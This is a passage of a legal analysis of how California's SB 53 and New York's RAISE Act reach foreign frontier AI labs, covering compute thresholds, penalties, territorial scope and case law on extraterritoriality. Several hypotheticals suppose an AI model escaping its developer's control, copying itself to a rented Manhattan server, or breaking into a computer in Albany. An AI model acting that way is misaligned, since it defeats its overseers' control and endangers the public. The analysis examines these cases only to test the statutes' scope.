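Singer and Phillips-Robins judged in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Carnegie Endowment commentary, October 2025) that the threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models. They cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. Their judgment still appears to hold for DeepSeek's V4, though Chinese labs' models are now much closer to the threshold than Kimi K2 was in mid-2025.

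They haven't come closer to the threshold partly because they have less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The size of a company's largest training run can't be inferred from its total spending, but lower spending makes a run above 10^26 operations less likely.

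These figures do not establish whether European labs such as France's Mistral meet the thresholds. They also do not rule out that a lab has trained a larger model without releasing it, which alone would make the lab a frontier developer.

### Labs that do not publish their compute

A developer above the threshold must report even if it has never published a figure and outsiders can't work one out. The developer can usually calculate its own total, but the state would have to show that the model was above the threshold before it could enforce the duty.

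Neither statute requires developers to publish their compute. The transparency report that a frontier developer must post with each new model covers its release date, languages, intended uses and similar matters, but not the number of operations. New York's DIGIT can decide what goes into the disclosure statements that large frontier developers file, so it could ask for the number there. But a lab that considers itself below the threshold files nothing and doesn't have to explain how it reached that conclusion.

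Suppose an official learns that a lab ran 30,000 H800s for 150 days to train a single model. The lab is a frontier developer if utilisation was 35%, which gives 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but not if it was 15%, which gives 5.8 × 10^25. Uncertainty of this size hardly matters for a model at a tenth of the threshold, but it could defeat a case against a lab near the threshold.

Officials often would not even know the number of chips. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed 1,604 job postings from Chinese AI companies and found some of the kinds of chips they were working with, but not how much compute they had. Press reports can also be misleading. According to ChinAI, stories that DeepSeek and Zhipu trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips are false.

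SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of covered models and developers each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or company is covered. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that let a developer know before training begins whether it will be covered. These aims can conflict with accuracy and with outside verification. For example, a threshold based on a model's test scores would be easier for outsiders to check than one based on compute, but a developer couldn't know whether it met the threshold until the model existed.

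### Capable models below the line

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still be dangerous. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best models. If a model of that size escaped its developer's control and injured someone in Oakland, neither statute would require a report.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concludes that China's open approach lets it innovate close to the frontier despite significant limits on its compute. Both findings suggest that compute is an increasingly poor guide to which foreign models could cause serious harm.

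Kimi K3 may be an even stronger example, if it is below the threshold. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leading American models on Epoch's index of general capability. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, says the model found 16 previously unknown security flaws in open-source software. It was worse at exploiting flaws, failing 75% of tests that involved taking over the core of an operating system.

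California's legislators knew that they were leaving such models out. In SB 53's findings, they said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Singer and Phillips-Robins made a similar point about DeepSeek. A US government testing center had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

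California encourages voluntary reports about models below the threshold, but only from "a frontier developer", meaning a company that has crossed the threshold with another model. The clause refers to critical safety incidents involving models that are not frontier models, even though the statute defines such incidents in terms of frontier models. Presumably the legislature meant events that would qualify if the model were larger. New York's statute has no equivalent clause.

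### State laboratories and state-owned companies

Under both statutes, a frontier developer must be a "person". The RAISE Act's definition of the word includes individuals, partnerships, companies, corporations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 doesn't define it, so a California court would have to rely on the state's general rules for interpreting statutes.

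New York's definition seems to exclude a laboratory that is part of a foreign government. If a defence ministry trained a frontier model at its own research institute and lost control of it, the institute would have no duty to report to DIGIT, even if people were killed. The definition does not seem to exclude a private company that trains a model under a government contract or with public money, because it remains a company whoever funds the training.

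It is harder to say whether the list covers state-owned companies, and no court has ruled on the point. The list includes "company" and "corporation" without any test of who owns the shares, which favours including them. But the words "any other nongovernmental organization" imply that everything earlier on the list is also nongovernmental, and a company wholly owned by a ministry would argue that this excludes it. Inclusion is the better reading for a business that is legally separate from the government and sells products like any other, because otherwise a lab could escape the law by selling itself to the state. The argument for exclusion is stronger the more a company resembles a government department, for instance if officials run it directly and it has no customers.

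New York exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" when they do academic research on AI models. A private university in Seoul that trained a frontier model wouldn't qualify. A public one might not need the exemption, because it could argue that it was a government body. If several institutions each supplied part of the computing power for one model, New York could treat them as a single person under its phrase about groups acting in concert. SB 53 has neither that phrase nor an exemption for universities.

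### A duty without a fine

Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, but California's penalties under section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller foreign lab can therefore have a duty to report but face no fine for failing to do so. New York's section 1427 limits penalties in the same way.

| Developer | Must it report? | Maximum fine in California | Maximum fine in New York |
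|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained or begun no model above the threshold | No | None | None |
| Frontier developer that is not large | Yes | None | None |
| Large frontier developer | Yes | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A start-up could realistically become a small frontier developer. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 80 million H800-hours would cost $160 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it had sold anything. If a start-up in Toronto spent that much on a model, lost control of it and hid a resulting injury, it would break both laws, assuming that they reach Toronto, but neither attorney general could fine it under them.

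The two states might have other ways to enforce the duty. Both statutes preserve remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law applies to unlawful business practices in general. An attorney general could argue that an unreported incident is such a practice and ask a court to order the report. The company would reply that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large developers. That reply is stronger against a fine than against an order to comply, but no court has considered either under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act doesn't allow private lawsuits over violations, even by people who were injured.

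The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a foreign company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one unreported incident is 0.2% of that revenue, and the state would still have to collect it abroad. A lab that concealed four incidents could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York if each counted as a separate violation, though the actual fines would depend on severity.

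New York also has a $1,000-a-day penalty for large frontier developers that operate in the state without a current disclosure statement or fail to correct false information in one. It doesn't apply to missed incident reports. A foreign lab that ignored New York's registration system for a full year would risk $365,000 under this penalty, less than it would risk for a single unreported incident.

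## New York's limit to models developed, deployed or operating in the state

A foreign lab above the computing threshold must report to New York only if the model that failed has some connection with the state. Section 1425 of the RAISE Act limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York.

Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) reproduces the same sentence from the version passed in 2025, where it appeared under a different section number. Legislators kept this limit when they rewrote the act in March 2026, so they probably intended it. Such a limit may also help New York defend the law against constitutional challenges.

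### A test of the model

Section 1425 depends on where the model is developed, deployed or operating, not on where the developer does business or where the incident happens. Suppose a lab in Seoul sells a chatbot model in New York but develops and runs a more capable successor only in Korea. If the lab loses control of the chatbot model and someone in Busan is hurt, the lab must report to DIGIT within 72 hours, even though the victim and all the lab's staff are in Korea. If the successor causes the same injury, the lab does not have to report it to New York, even though it sells the chatbot there.

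Section 1425 rules out applying the law to a model with no connection to New York, such as the lab's successor model. The lab's opponents could still argue that it must report on the successor, because the duty covers incidents pertaining to "one or more of its frontier models" and the definition of a frontier model has no territorial limit. On that reading, a developer with one model in New York might have to report on all of its frontier models.

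Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's client alert, addresses its compliance advice to companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models. The legal test, however, is whether the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company's models may therefore be out of scope even if it has a large sales office in Manhattan, and a developer with no American customers may still have a model that is in scope.

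The limit in Section 1425 applies to the whole law, including the requirement that large developers send DIGIT summaries of risk from internal use. The Seoul lab could therefore leave the successor out of those summaries as well.

Some incidents involve more than one model, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did. If a foreign lab had a similar incident and one of the models was on sale in New York, the lab would have to report the incident because it would pertain to that model.

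It can also be hard to tell whether a modified model counts as a new one, because labs often build models by training older ones further. New York's transparency rules refer to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a model can change substantially and still be the same model. A lab that had fine-tuned its New York product for internal research would therefore have trouble arguing that the modified copy was out of scope. A successor trained from scratch is clearly a different model.

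A lab can also use a held-back model to train a smaller one sold in New York, a method called knowledge distillation. Selling the smaller model doesn't bring the held-back one into scope. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the version of the RAISE Act passed that year counted some distilled models as frontier models if training them cost more than $5 million. The present definition has no such provision, so an incident involving the smaller model may also go unreported if its training fell below the computing threshold.

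The clause is in the present tense, which matters when a model enters the state after an accident. Suppose a lab in Tokyo learns in January 2027 that an unreleased model has injured a technician, and starts selling the model in New York in March. The model was out of scope in January, so the 72-hour deadline never started, and the statute doesn't require a developer to report old incidents when it enters the market. If the lab instead first learned of the injury in April, it would probably have to report it, because New Yorkers could use the model by then.

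### Deployment

The RAISE Act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate." A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The definition doesn't settle where deployment happens. If a lab in Paris runs its model on French servers and sells access to a law firm in Albany, at least part of the deployment is in New York, because the firm can use the model there. The lab could argue that it deploys the model only in France, but by that reasoning any developer could avoid this part of the clause by renting servers in New Jersey.

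A lab that tries to keep New Yorkers out has a better argument that the act doesn't cover it. If a lab in Singapore blocks connections from the United States and a student in Ithaca uses a VPN to appear to be in Malaysia, the lab hasn't made the model available to the student in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The argument weakens if the lab knows thousands of people are doing this and accepts payment from their New York bank cards. The act sets no standard for how effective a block must be.

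New York's law may also cover a foreign lab's model when an American company offers it in the state. If the Singapore lab licenses its model to a cloud provider that offers it to customers in Buffalo, the model is in scope even if the lab has no contracts with those customers, because section 1425 doesn't require the developer itself to deploy it. The duty to report still falls on the lab, because the provider didn't train the model and so isn't its frontier developer. This is awkward in practice, since the provider may see an incident in its own logs days before the lab hears of it.

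### Weights that anyone can download

Posting a frontier model's weights online for anyone to download is deployment. The words "modification" and "copying" fit a download better than a chatbot, whose customers normally can't copy the model. Deployment doesn't require a sale or contract, so a lab that gives its model away is treated the same as one that charges for it.

A worldwide release is less clearly a deployment in New York. The lab might say that it posted the files from Hangzhou for the whole world and did nothing in New York or specifically for it. If availability in the state were enough, every public release would count as deployment there, and the words "in New York state" would not exclude any open model.

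The better reading is that the release still counts as deployment in New York. People there can download the weights as easily as people anywhere else, and legislators defined deployment by what other people can do with a model, not by where the developer intended it to be used. The question also has limited practical importance, because the model will be "operating" in New York as soon as someone there runs a copy, which would happen within hours of release for a popular model.

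A licence that forbids use in New York would help the lab less than a regional block does. New Yorkers could download the files anyway, and a copy run there in breach of the licence would still be operating in the state.

### Development

The RAISE Act defines neither "develop" nor "operate". Development must include training, and it probably includes more, since legislators used the narrower word "trained" to define a frontier developer. In the ordinary sense, developing a model includes writing the training software, preparing the data and rating the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

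If developing part of a model in New York is enough to bring it into scope, a Paris lab's model is in scope when an engineer living in Brooklyn spends a year writing its training code, even if nobody outside the company has ever used the model. The same is true if the lab rents a data centre near Buffalo for ten days of fine-tuning.

Taken literally, though, "in part" has no lower limit. If an engineer from a Paris lab fixed one bug while visiting New York, the law would cover the model. It might also cover a model that used a method published by a New York professor, even if the lab had never contacted the professor. A sensible test would count only work that people in New York do for the developer on that particular model, and would ignore trivial contributions. But the statute doesn't contain that test, and a lab with one junior employee in the state couldn't be sure whether the law applied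 to it.

Storage seems to be outside the clause. The New York State Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities, but section 1425 leaves out storage. If a lab in Tokyo kept a backup copy of an unreleased model's weights in a data centre near Buffalo, and did nothing else with the model in New York, the model would apparently be out of scope. If someone then stole the weights from that building and used them to hurt someone in Japan, the lab would apparently have no duty to report it to New York.

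### Operation

A model is operating in New York when computers there are running it, wherever its users are. If the Tokyo lab used the Buffalo data centre to answer questions from customers in Osaka, the model would be in scope.

Internal use is harder to classify. Suppose the Tokyo lab has researchers in Manhattan who use an unreleased model that runs on Japanese servers. Their access isn't deployment, because they are the lab's own staff and not third parties. The lab could argue that the model operates in Japan and merely sends text to New York. But the researchers control it from Manhattan, and it may be editing files on their machines, so it is natural to say that the model operates partly there. Every incident report must also state whether internal use was involved, which shows that legislators were concerned about it. The better reading is that regular use by a New York office brings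 the model into scope.

Giving a model to an outside testing company in Brooklyn for evaluation isn't deployment, because the definition of "deploy" makes an exception for it. The exception applies only to that word, so if the company runs the model on its own computers, the model is still operating in New York.

Section 1425 also doesn't specify who must be operating the model. If a thief stole a model from a lab in Seoul and ran a copy in Queens, the model would be "operating" in New York, although the lab never offered it there. The same would be true if a model escaped from the lab and copied itself to a rented server in Manhattan. If someone then died as a result, the lab would have to report the incident once it knew enough. The text doesn't require the developer's consent, though the lab would object that a criminal shouldn't be able to subject it to New York's law. The state would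 also want to know about a stolen model running there.

It is less clear whether a model operates in New York if it runs in Seoul and breaks into a computer in Albany. In the narrow sense, a model operates only where the computers running it are, which here is Seoul. But an agent that issues commands to a machine in Albany does part of its work there, so the clause can reasonably cover it. It would be a stretch to include a model whose only effect in New York was indirect, such as an Albany investor's losses from a cyberattack in Korea.

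### The presumption against reaching beyond the state

New York courts start by presuming that the state's statutes don't apply to conduct outside the state. Two decisions of the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, are relevant to how courts might read section 1425.

In *Goshen v. Mut. Life Ins. Co.* (2002), the New York Court of Appeals considered a consumer protection statute that prohibits deceptive business practices "in this state". Paul Goshen, a Florida resident, had bought life insurance in Florida from a company with extensive ties to New York. He alleged that the company had devised a misleading sales scheme in New York. The court dismissed his claim because the customer had to be deceived in New York, and this sale took place in Florida. In a companion case about slow internet service, the court revived only the New York customers' claims.

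*Goshen* shows that a court will look for whatever the statute requires to happen in the state. Under the consumer statute, that was the deception of a customer, so planning the scheme in New York wasn't enough. Under section 1425, the model must be developed, deployed or operated in New York, and any one of these is enough. A court that followed *Goshen* closely would have no reason to also require that the accident happen there.

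In a later antitrust case, *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd*, Chief Judge Lippman (2012) wrote that the "established presumption" is against "the extraterritorial operation of New York law". The plaintiff was the New York branch of a German reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. It had bought cover of its own in the London market, where a single new company, Equitas, later took over the handling of certain old claims. The branch alleged that this had ended competition between London insurers over how well they treated their customers, causing it to lose money.

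The court dismissed the case, finding that the branch hadn't alleged harm to competition across the worldwide market and that New York's antitrust statute wouldn't have reached the London arrangement anyway. The arrangement had no particular connection with New York, and the loss fell there only because the branch happened to be there. The court would have applied the statute to an entirely foreign conspiracy only if it had "a very close nexus" with injury to competition in New York. Conway, Wachtell and colleagues (2012) also stressed that the British conduct had only incidental effects in the state, in a law firm memorandum on the decision, *Limits on Extraterritorial Reach of State Law*.

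A foreign lab could use this decision to argue that section 1425 only limits the law's scope. Under that section, the article "shall only apply" to models with a connection to New York, which doesn't mean it applies to everything those models do abroad. On this argument, the presumption still excludes an accident in Busan, even if the model is on sale in Manhattan.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Legislators considered territory and chose to require a connection between the model and New York. What the law requires is also partly local, since the lab must send a report to an office in New York, and the law doesn't tell it how to run its laboratory in Korea. The purpose of the report also weakens the argument, because legislators wrote in their findings that reporting helps the government monitor models that may threaten the public. If a model has escaped its developer's control in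 Busan, New Yorkers who use the same model have good reason to want their government to know.

The lab would do better to use the presumption to narrow the words "in part". If a court has to decide whether the engineer's hotel-room bug fix counts, the presumption favours ignoring it. The presumption also somewhat helps the lab that posted its weights for the whole world, because a global release is no more connected to New York than the London insurance arrangement was. It helps a lab with a permanent research team in Brooklyn much less.

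*Global Reinsurance* is an imperfect guide even on these points. Lippman relied heavily on the limits that Congress had set on federal antitrust law, which New York's antitrust statute resembles. Congress has set no comparable limits on reports of AI incidents. Lippman also called the case "a rare instance" and denied that it placed any new limitation on the antitrust statute. The consumer statute in *Goshen* also lacked the words "in whole or in part". By including them in the RAISE Act, New York's legislators showed that they expected it to cover models developed or used mostly elsewhere.

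### The four test cases under section 1425

| Test case | Is the model in scope? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | Yes | A court might use the presumption to exclude accidents abroad, but probably wouldn't |
| The model held back | No | Work on the model in New York, use by a New York office, or a close relationship to the model on sale |
| The free download | Probably | A court might require some effort by the lab to reach New York, at least until someone there runs a copy |
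| The model kept at home | No | A New York engineer or data centre, or a stolen or escaped copy running in the state |

A lab can control some of these facts. It can keep an unreleased model out of scope by training it outside New York and barring its New York staff from using it. That would disrupt a lab with a large research team in the state, but it might barely affect one with only a sales office there. New York would then have no right under the RAISE Act to learn of accidents involving that model, even if it were the lab's most capable.

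If a foreign lab keeps its model at home, its duty to report can change during an incident. The RAISE Act does not cover a theft of the model in Seoul that injures someone there. If the thieves later run the model on a server in Queens and injure someone else, the lab must report an incident. It is unclear whether the report must mention the earlier injury, but it would be hard to write the required description without mentioning the theft.

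In 2025 DLA Piper thought it unclear whether any developer would be covered by only one of the two state laws. Now that the laws' definitions match, New York's section 1425 is the most likely reason that would happen. A foreign model that its developer has not released falls outside New York's law. California's law has no territorial clause, so whether it covers such a model depends on how courts interpret it.

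### The disclosure statement and the public list

Under section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A large foreign developer would have to file if it sold a frontier model in New York and, on the better reading of "deploy", even if it only posted the model's weights for anyone to download.

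The registration rule uses the same three verbs as section 1425, but it applies only if the large developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York. If a thief runs a lab's stolen model in Queens, the model is operating in New York for incident reporting, but the lab needn't register because it isn't the one operating the model.

The statement must give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
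- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- certain owners;
- three contacts, who are responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the statement lists only owners of at least 50%. So it would include a foreign government's investment fund that owned 8% of a private lab, but not one that owned 40% of a listed lab.

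A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify whether those shares depend on revenue, business in New York or the number of companies. The method could considerably change how much a foreign lab with few New York customers pays.

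The contacts are probably the most useful item for learning about incidents abroad. Without them, an official in New York who read about an accident at a lab in Seoul might not know whom to call. The statute doesn't require the developer to list its models, say where it trained them or identify which ones are in New York. DIGIT may ask for more, since the statement must contain all the information the office requires. Asking which models have a connection with the state would resolve many disputes over scope before any accident.

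DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. If a foreign lab appears on the list, that would suggest it considers at least one of its models to be in scope, but not necessarily all of them. A lab's absence would be harder to interpret, because the lab might be below the revenue or computing threshold, have no model in New York, or be ignoring the law.

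Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published two days after DIGIT opened its registration portal, notes that the portal requires a login and that the state's announcement named no covered or registered companies. Neither that article nor EconoTimes's description of the system a week later mentions any DIGIT rule or guidance on what it means to develop, deploy or operate a model "in part" in New York. Unless DIGIT clarifies this, each large foreign developer will have to decide for itself by 1 January whether its connection with the state is enough for the law to apply.

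## California's silence on territory

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, but SB 53 has no equivalent limit. A foreign lab's duty to report an accident with a model it never offered in California therefore depends on how courts interpret that omission. SB 53's closing provisions exempt developers where the act strictly conflicts with their contracts with federal bodies, and where federal law preempts it. They contain no exception for foreign companies, foreign accidents or models that nobody in California can use.

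Taken literally, the duty covers every frontier developer and "any critical safety incident" involving any of its frontier models. If a lab in Seoul lost control of an unreleased model and a technician died, the lab would have to report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days, even if it had never had a customer in California.

California courts don't always take such wording literally, because they presume that legislators didn't mean a statute to apply outside the state. SB 53 therefore has two main readings, and no court has chosen between them. On the broad reading, the duty covers incidents anywhere in the world, while the narrow reading limits it to incidents with some connection to California, though the text doesn't specify what connection.

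### How California courts apply the presumption

*North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916) concerned Oscar Anderson, whom a San Francisco company had hired in that city to work in Alaska for the 1914 season. Anderson was injured there, and a California commission awarded him compensation. The California Supreme Court at first upheld the award, reasoning that California's compensation law had become part of a contract made in San Francisco. After a rehearing, it annulled the award.

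The court assumed that legislators could make employers pay for injuries outside California, but presumed that they hadn't meant to. It would apply a statute to events elsewhere only if the legislators' intention to do so was "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from the act's language, purpose, subject matter or history. The compensation act's conditions for payment didn't include where the injury had to happen, but the court did not infer from this omission that the act covered injuries everywhere.

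Other features of the act counted against Anderson. Compensation under the act replaced any other liability, so applying it in Alaska would have displaced Alaska's own rules about injuries. In 1915, after the accident, California's legislature expressly added a power to hear some cases about injuries outside the state, which suggested that the original act didn't cover them.

An express provision on territory can make a large difference. In 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California award to a worker, Palma, for an injury in Alaska (opinion on FindLaw). Palma had also signed up in San Francisco for a salmon season, but by then California's act expressly addressed injuries outside the state.

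California's legislators could likewise settle whether SB 53 applies to foreign labs by adding one sentence. But if they added it in 2027, a foreign lab that had concealed an accident in 2026 could cite the amendment as evidence that the earlier version didn't apply to foreign labs. The court in Anderson's case called such evidence only "more or less significant".

In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999), the California Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption. Shareholders accused Diamond, a San Jose graphics hardware maker, and several of its executives of inflating its share price with false statements. The securities statute prohibited such statements "in this state", and Diamond argued that only people who had traded its shares in California could sue.

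The court disagreed by five votes to two. It reasoned that the false statements that created liability were made in California, so compensating buyers in other states didn't extend the statute beyond California. Legislators had also left the words "in this state" out of the section that gave buyers a remedy, and the court refused to insert them. Justice Brown, dissenting, quoted a letter from Harold Marsh, a law professor who had helped draft the statute. Marsh wrote that the drafters had tried to protect California investors while recognising that "California cannot rule the United States".

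The most recent of the three decisions, *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), concerned three instructors from Colorado and Arizona who worked in many states training customers of Oracle, a software company headquartered in California. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California.

For their work outside California, the instructors relied on the state's unfair competition law, which covers "any unlawful" business practice, and argued that Oracle had broken federal overtime rules. The court applied the presumption and rejected this claim, although Oracle had decided mainly at its California headquarters that the instructors weren't entitled to overtime. Only the failure to pay overtime when it was due was unlawful, and the agreed facts didn't establish where Oracle had paid the instructors. The court left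 open whether the law would apply if Oracle had paid, or underpaid, them in California.

### Where a failure to report takes place

Under SB 53's reporting rule, a developer is liable for failing to tell Cal OES that it lost control of a model, not for the loss of control itself. If that failure takes place in California, where the report was due, the state is regulating local conduct, as it was in *Diamond Multimedia*, and the presumption against extraterritoriality doesn't apply.

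The court's remark in *Sullivan* about the place of payment gives this argument some support, since it suggests that where a company should have performed its duty can matter. But the remark was tentative, and wages "paid in California" could mean money sent from an office there or money received there. A report sent to California from Seoul would fit only the second meaning.

A foreign lab's best answer is Anderson's case. His employer was in San Francisco and a California commission had ordered it to pay, so the California Supreme Court could easily have described a refusal to pay as an omission there. The court looked instead at where the injury had happened, because the injury gave rise to the duty. If a court treated SB 53 the same way, it would look at the accident in Seoul rather than the missing report. Otherwise the presumption would never limit a law that requires people to send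 something to a state office. California could, for example, demand a report of every factory fire in the world and treat each missing report as a local event.

The state could reply that a report is much less intrusive than a compensation award. SB 53's duties are "cumulative with any other duties" and relieve nobody of obligations under other laws, so a Korean lab that reported to Cal OES would be just as answerable to Korean regulators. This weakens the comparison with Anderson's case, but the court there also refused to infer a wider reach from an omission, and that reasoning applies to SB 53 too.

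Federal courts face a similar problem with federal statutes. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that they first look for a clear indication that a provision applies abroad. If they find none, they ask whether conduct relevant to the provision's "focus" occurred in the United States. In the copyright case the article discusses, the judge decided that the provision regulated bypassing copy protection, and then considered where the bypassing had happened.

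The federal test helps clarify the disagreement, though it doesn't govern state statutes. Under that test, the relevant conduct is in California if the focus of SB 53's reporting rule is informing California officials, and abroad if the focus is accidents in laboratories. The first description is more accurate because the reporting section doesn't require developers to prevent accidents. Even so, a court could reasonably rely on Anderson's case to choose the second.

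The answer also matters for smaller developers, which SB 53 doesn't fine. The unfair competition law is one of the few ways California might enforce their duty to report, and *Sullivan* applied the presumption to that law as well. If a court decided that a Toronto start-up's failure to report had happened in Toronto, the attorney general probably couldn't use that law either.

### The case for the broad reading

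The California Legislature has previously limited an AI law to products available in the state. According to the official summary at the head of SB 53, an earlier law on training data applies to systems "made publicly available to Californians". The Legislature put no such phrase in SB 53's own provisions. It did make some of the bill's duties depend on releasing a model, such as the duty to publish a transparency report when deploying one. The duty to report incidents has no such condition, and under the rule in *Diamond Multimedia* a court shouldn't add one.

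The contrast with New York supports the same conclusion. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act, with the territorial clause, three months before California finished work on SB 53, so California's legislators could have copied the clause. This is weaker evidence than their own earlier law, because they may not have noticed the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis of the bill, compares the two states' deadlines, penalties and transparency rules but doesn't mention territory.

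The act's purposes also favour a wide reach. Legislators wanted to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, and the yearly review of the law's definitions has the same aim. If the world's most advanced lab were in Hangzhou, a law that excluded its accidents would not serve those purposes well.

Harm can also spread quickly from a foreign lab to California. If thieves stole a model in Tokyo and used it to injure someone there, they could attack a hospital in Fresno the same afternoon. A report filed within 15 days might come too late for that hospital, but it could warn others. If Cal OES received a report only after someone in California was hurt, the report would lose most of its benefit.

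Legislators also instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally and provided that if one application of it is invalid, the others remain in force. A court could therefore read the reporting duty broadly and, if the Constitution protected a particular foreign lab, excuse that lab without striking down the law for everyone else.

### The case for the narrow reading

Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that broad wording has failed to overcome the presumption before. The unfair competition law covers "any" unlawful business practice, but the California Supreme Court still found nothing in its language or history to justify applying it outside the state. The word "any" in SB 53's reporting rule may not be enough either. An instruction to construe an act liberally doesn't settle the matter, because a court must first decide what legislators meant to achieve.

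The findings at the start of SB 53 mostly concern California's leadership in AI, its companies and universities, and the technology's benefits for "Californians and the California economy". According to the findings, incident reports also help officials monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. That purpose applies better to a model sold in California than to one used only inside a foreign lab. But legislators can't have been concerned only with deployed models, because every report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

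The presumption also reflects respect for other governments. In Anderson's case the court refused to assume that California's legislators had meant to "trench upon the sovereign powers of any other jurisdiction". A Korean court or regulator might well object if California demanded a report on an accident in which a Korean company's unreleased model injured a Korean worker. Requiring a short report is a small intrusion, but its contents could be sensitive.

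There is also a constitutional argument for the narrow reading. The court said in *Sullivan* that it would avoid an interpretation that raised serious constitutional questions if the language reasonably allowed another. The argument for the narrow reading is therefore stronger the more doubtful it is that California could constitutionally require a report from a lab with no ties to the state.

The narrow reading's main weakness is that a court would have to invent a required connection to California that the statute doesn't state. The simplest rule would be that the incident must happen in California, but that would exclude many incidents involving Californian companies. If a San Francisco lab ran a model in a Texas data centre and the model injured a patient in Ohio, the lab might not have to tell California about an accident it was responsible for, which the legislature is very unlikely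 to have intended.

A more workable version would accept any of several connections, such as a developer based in California, a model available there or a person hurt there. New York's legislators used three verbs to define their version, and lawyers will still argue about what those verbs cover. A California judge would have to define the required connection without any text to start from.

### The emergency notice

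In the reporting section, only the 24-hour rule for emergencies mentions jurisdiction. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer may notify a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". If a model controlling a chemical plant near Busan were about to release toxic gas, the agencies with jurisdiction would be the Korean emergency services.

A foreign lab could argue that California's legislators are unlikely to have ordered a Korean company to call the Korean police. Korea can decide whom its companies should call, and the rule ends with the words "as required by law". The rule would not have this odd result if legislators had in mind only emergencies connected with California. On this view, they left foreign emergencies to foreign authorities and did not intend them to be reported to Cal OES.

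But legislators needed flexible wording even for American emergencies. If a San Francisco developer's model endangered a hospital in Houston, the appropriate authority would be in Texas. Legislators could have required notice to "an authority of this state" and chose not to, which suggests that they expected some incidents to happen outside California. The same wording covers an incident in Busan, although they may have been thinking only of other American states.

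The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the emergency rule on the ground that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES, for instance when a developer detects that its model has helped someone make a bioweapon. That reason is unrelated to territory, and the committee added that a developer would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES after alerting the police. The emergency rule is therefore poor evidence that legislators wanted to keep foreign incidents away from Cal OES.

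### What lawyers, committees and Cal OES have written

The law firm Baker Botts' client alert *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California. The firm thinks California will probably try to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, just as it applies other laws to businesses with sufficient contacts there.

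This forecast about enforcement doesn't address whether a company that sells one model in California must report on another. But it does suggest looking for the connection to California in the developer's business, which neither the broad nor the strictest narrow reading does. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains coverage in terms of the computing used in training, and the Future of Privacy Forum explains it in terms of computing and revenue. The statute uses both tests, and a foreign lab can meet them without entering California.

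The question will affect more companies as training runs grow. Baker Botts cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some of their developers will presumably be foreign.

California's committee analyses contain hints about whether SB 53 reaches foreign labs, but they don't settle the question. The September analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, along with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the people who prepared it weren't thinking only of American companies. But the passage is a general introduction to the technology and doesn't apply the statute's computing threshold, which DeepSeek's models probably didn't meet.

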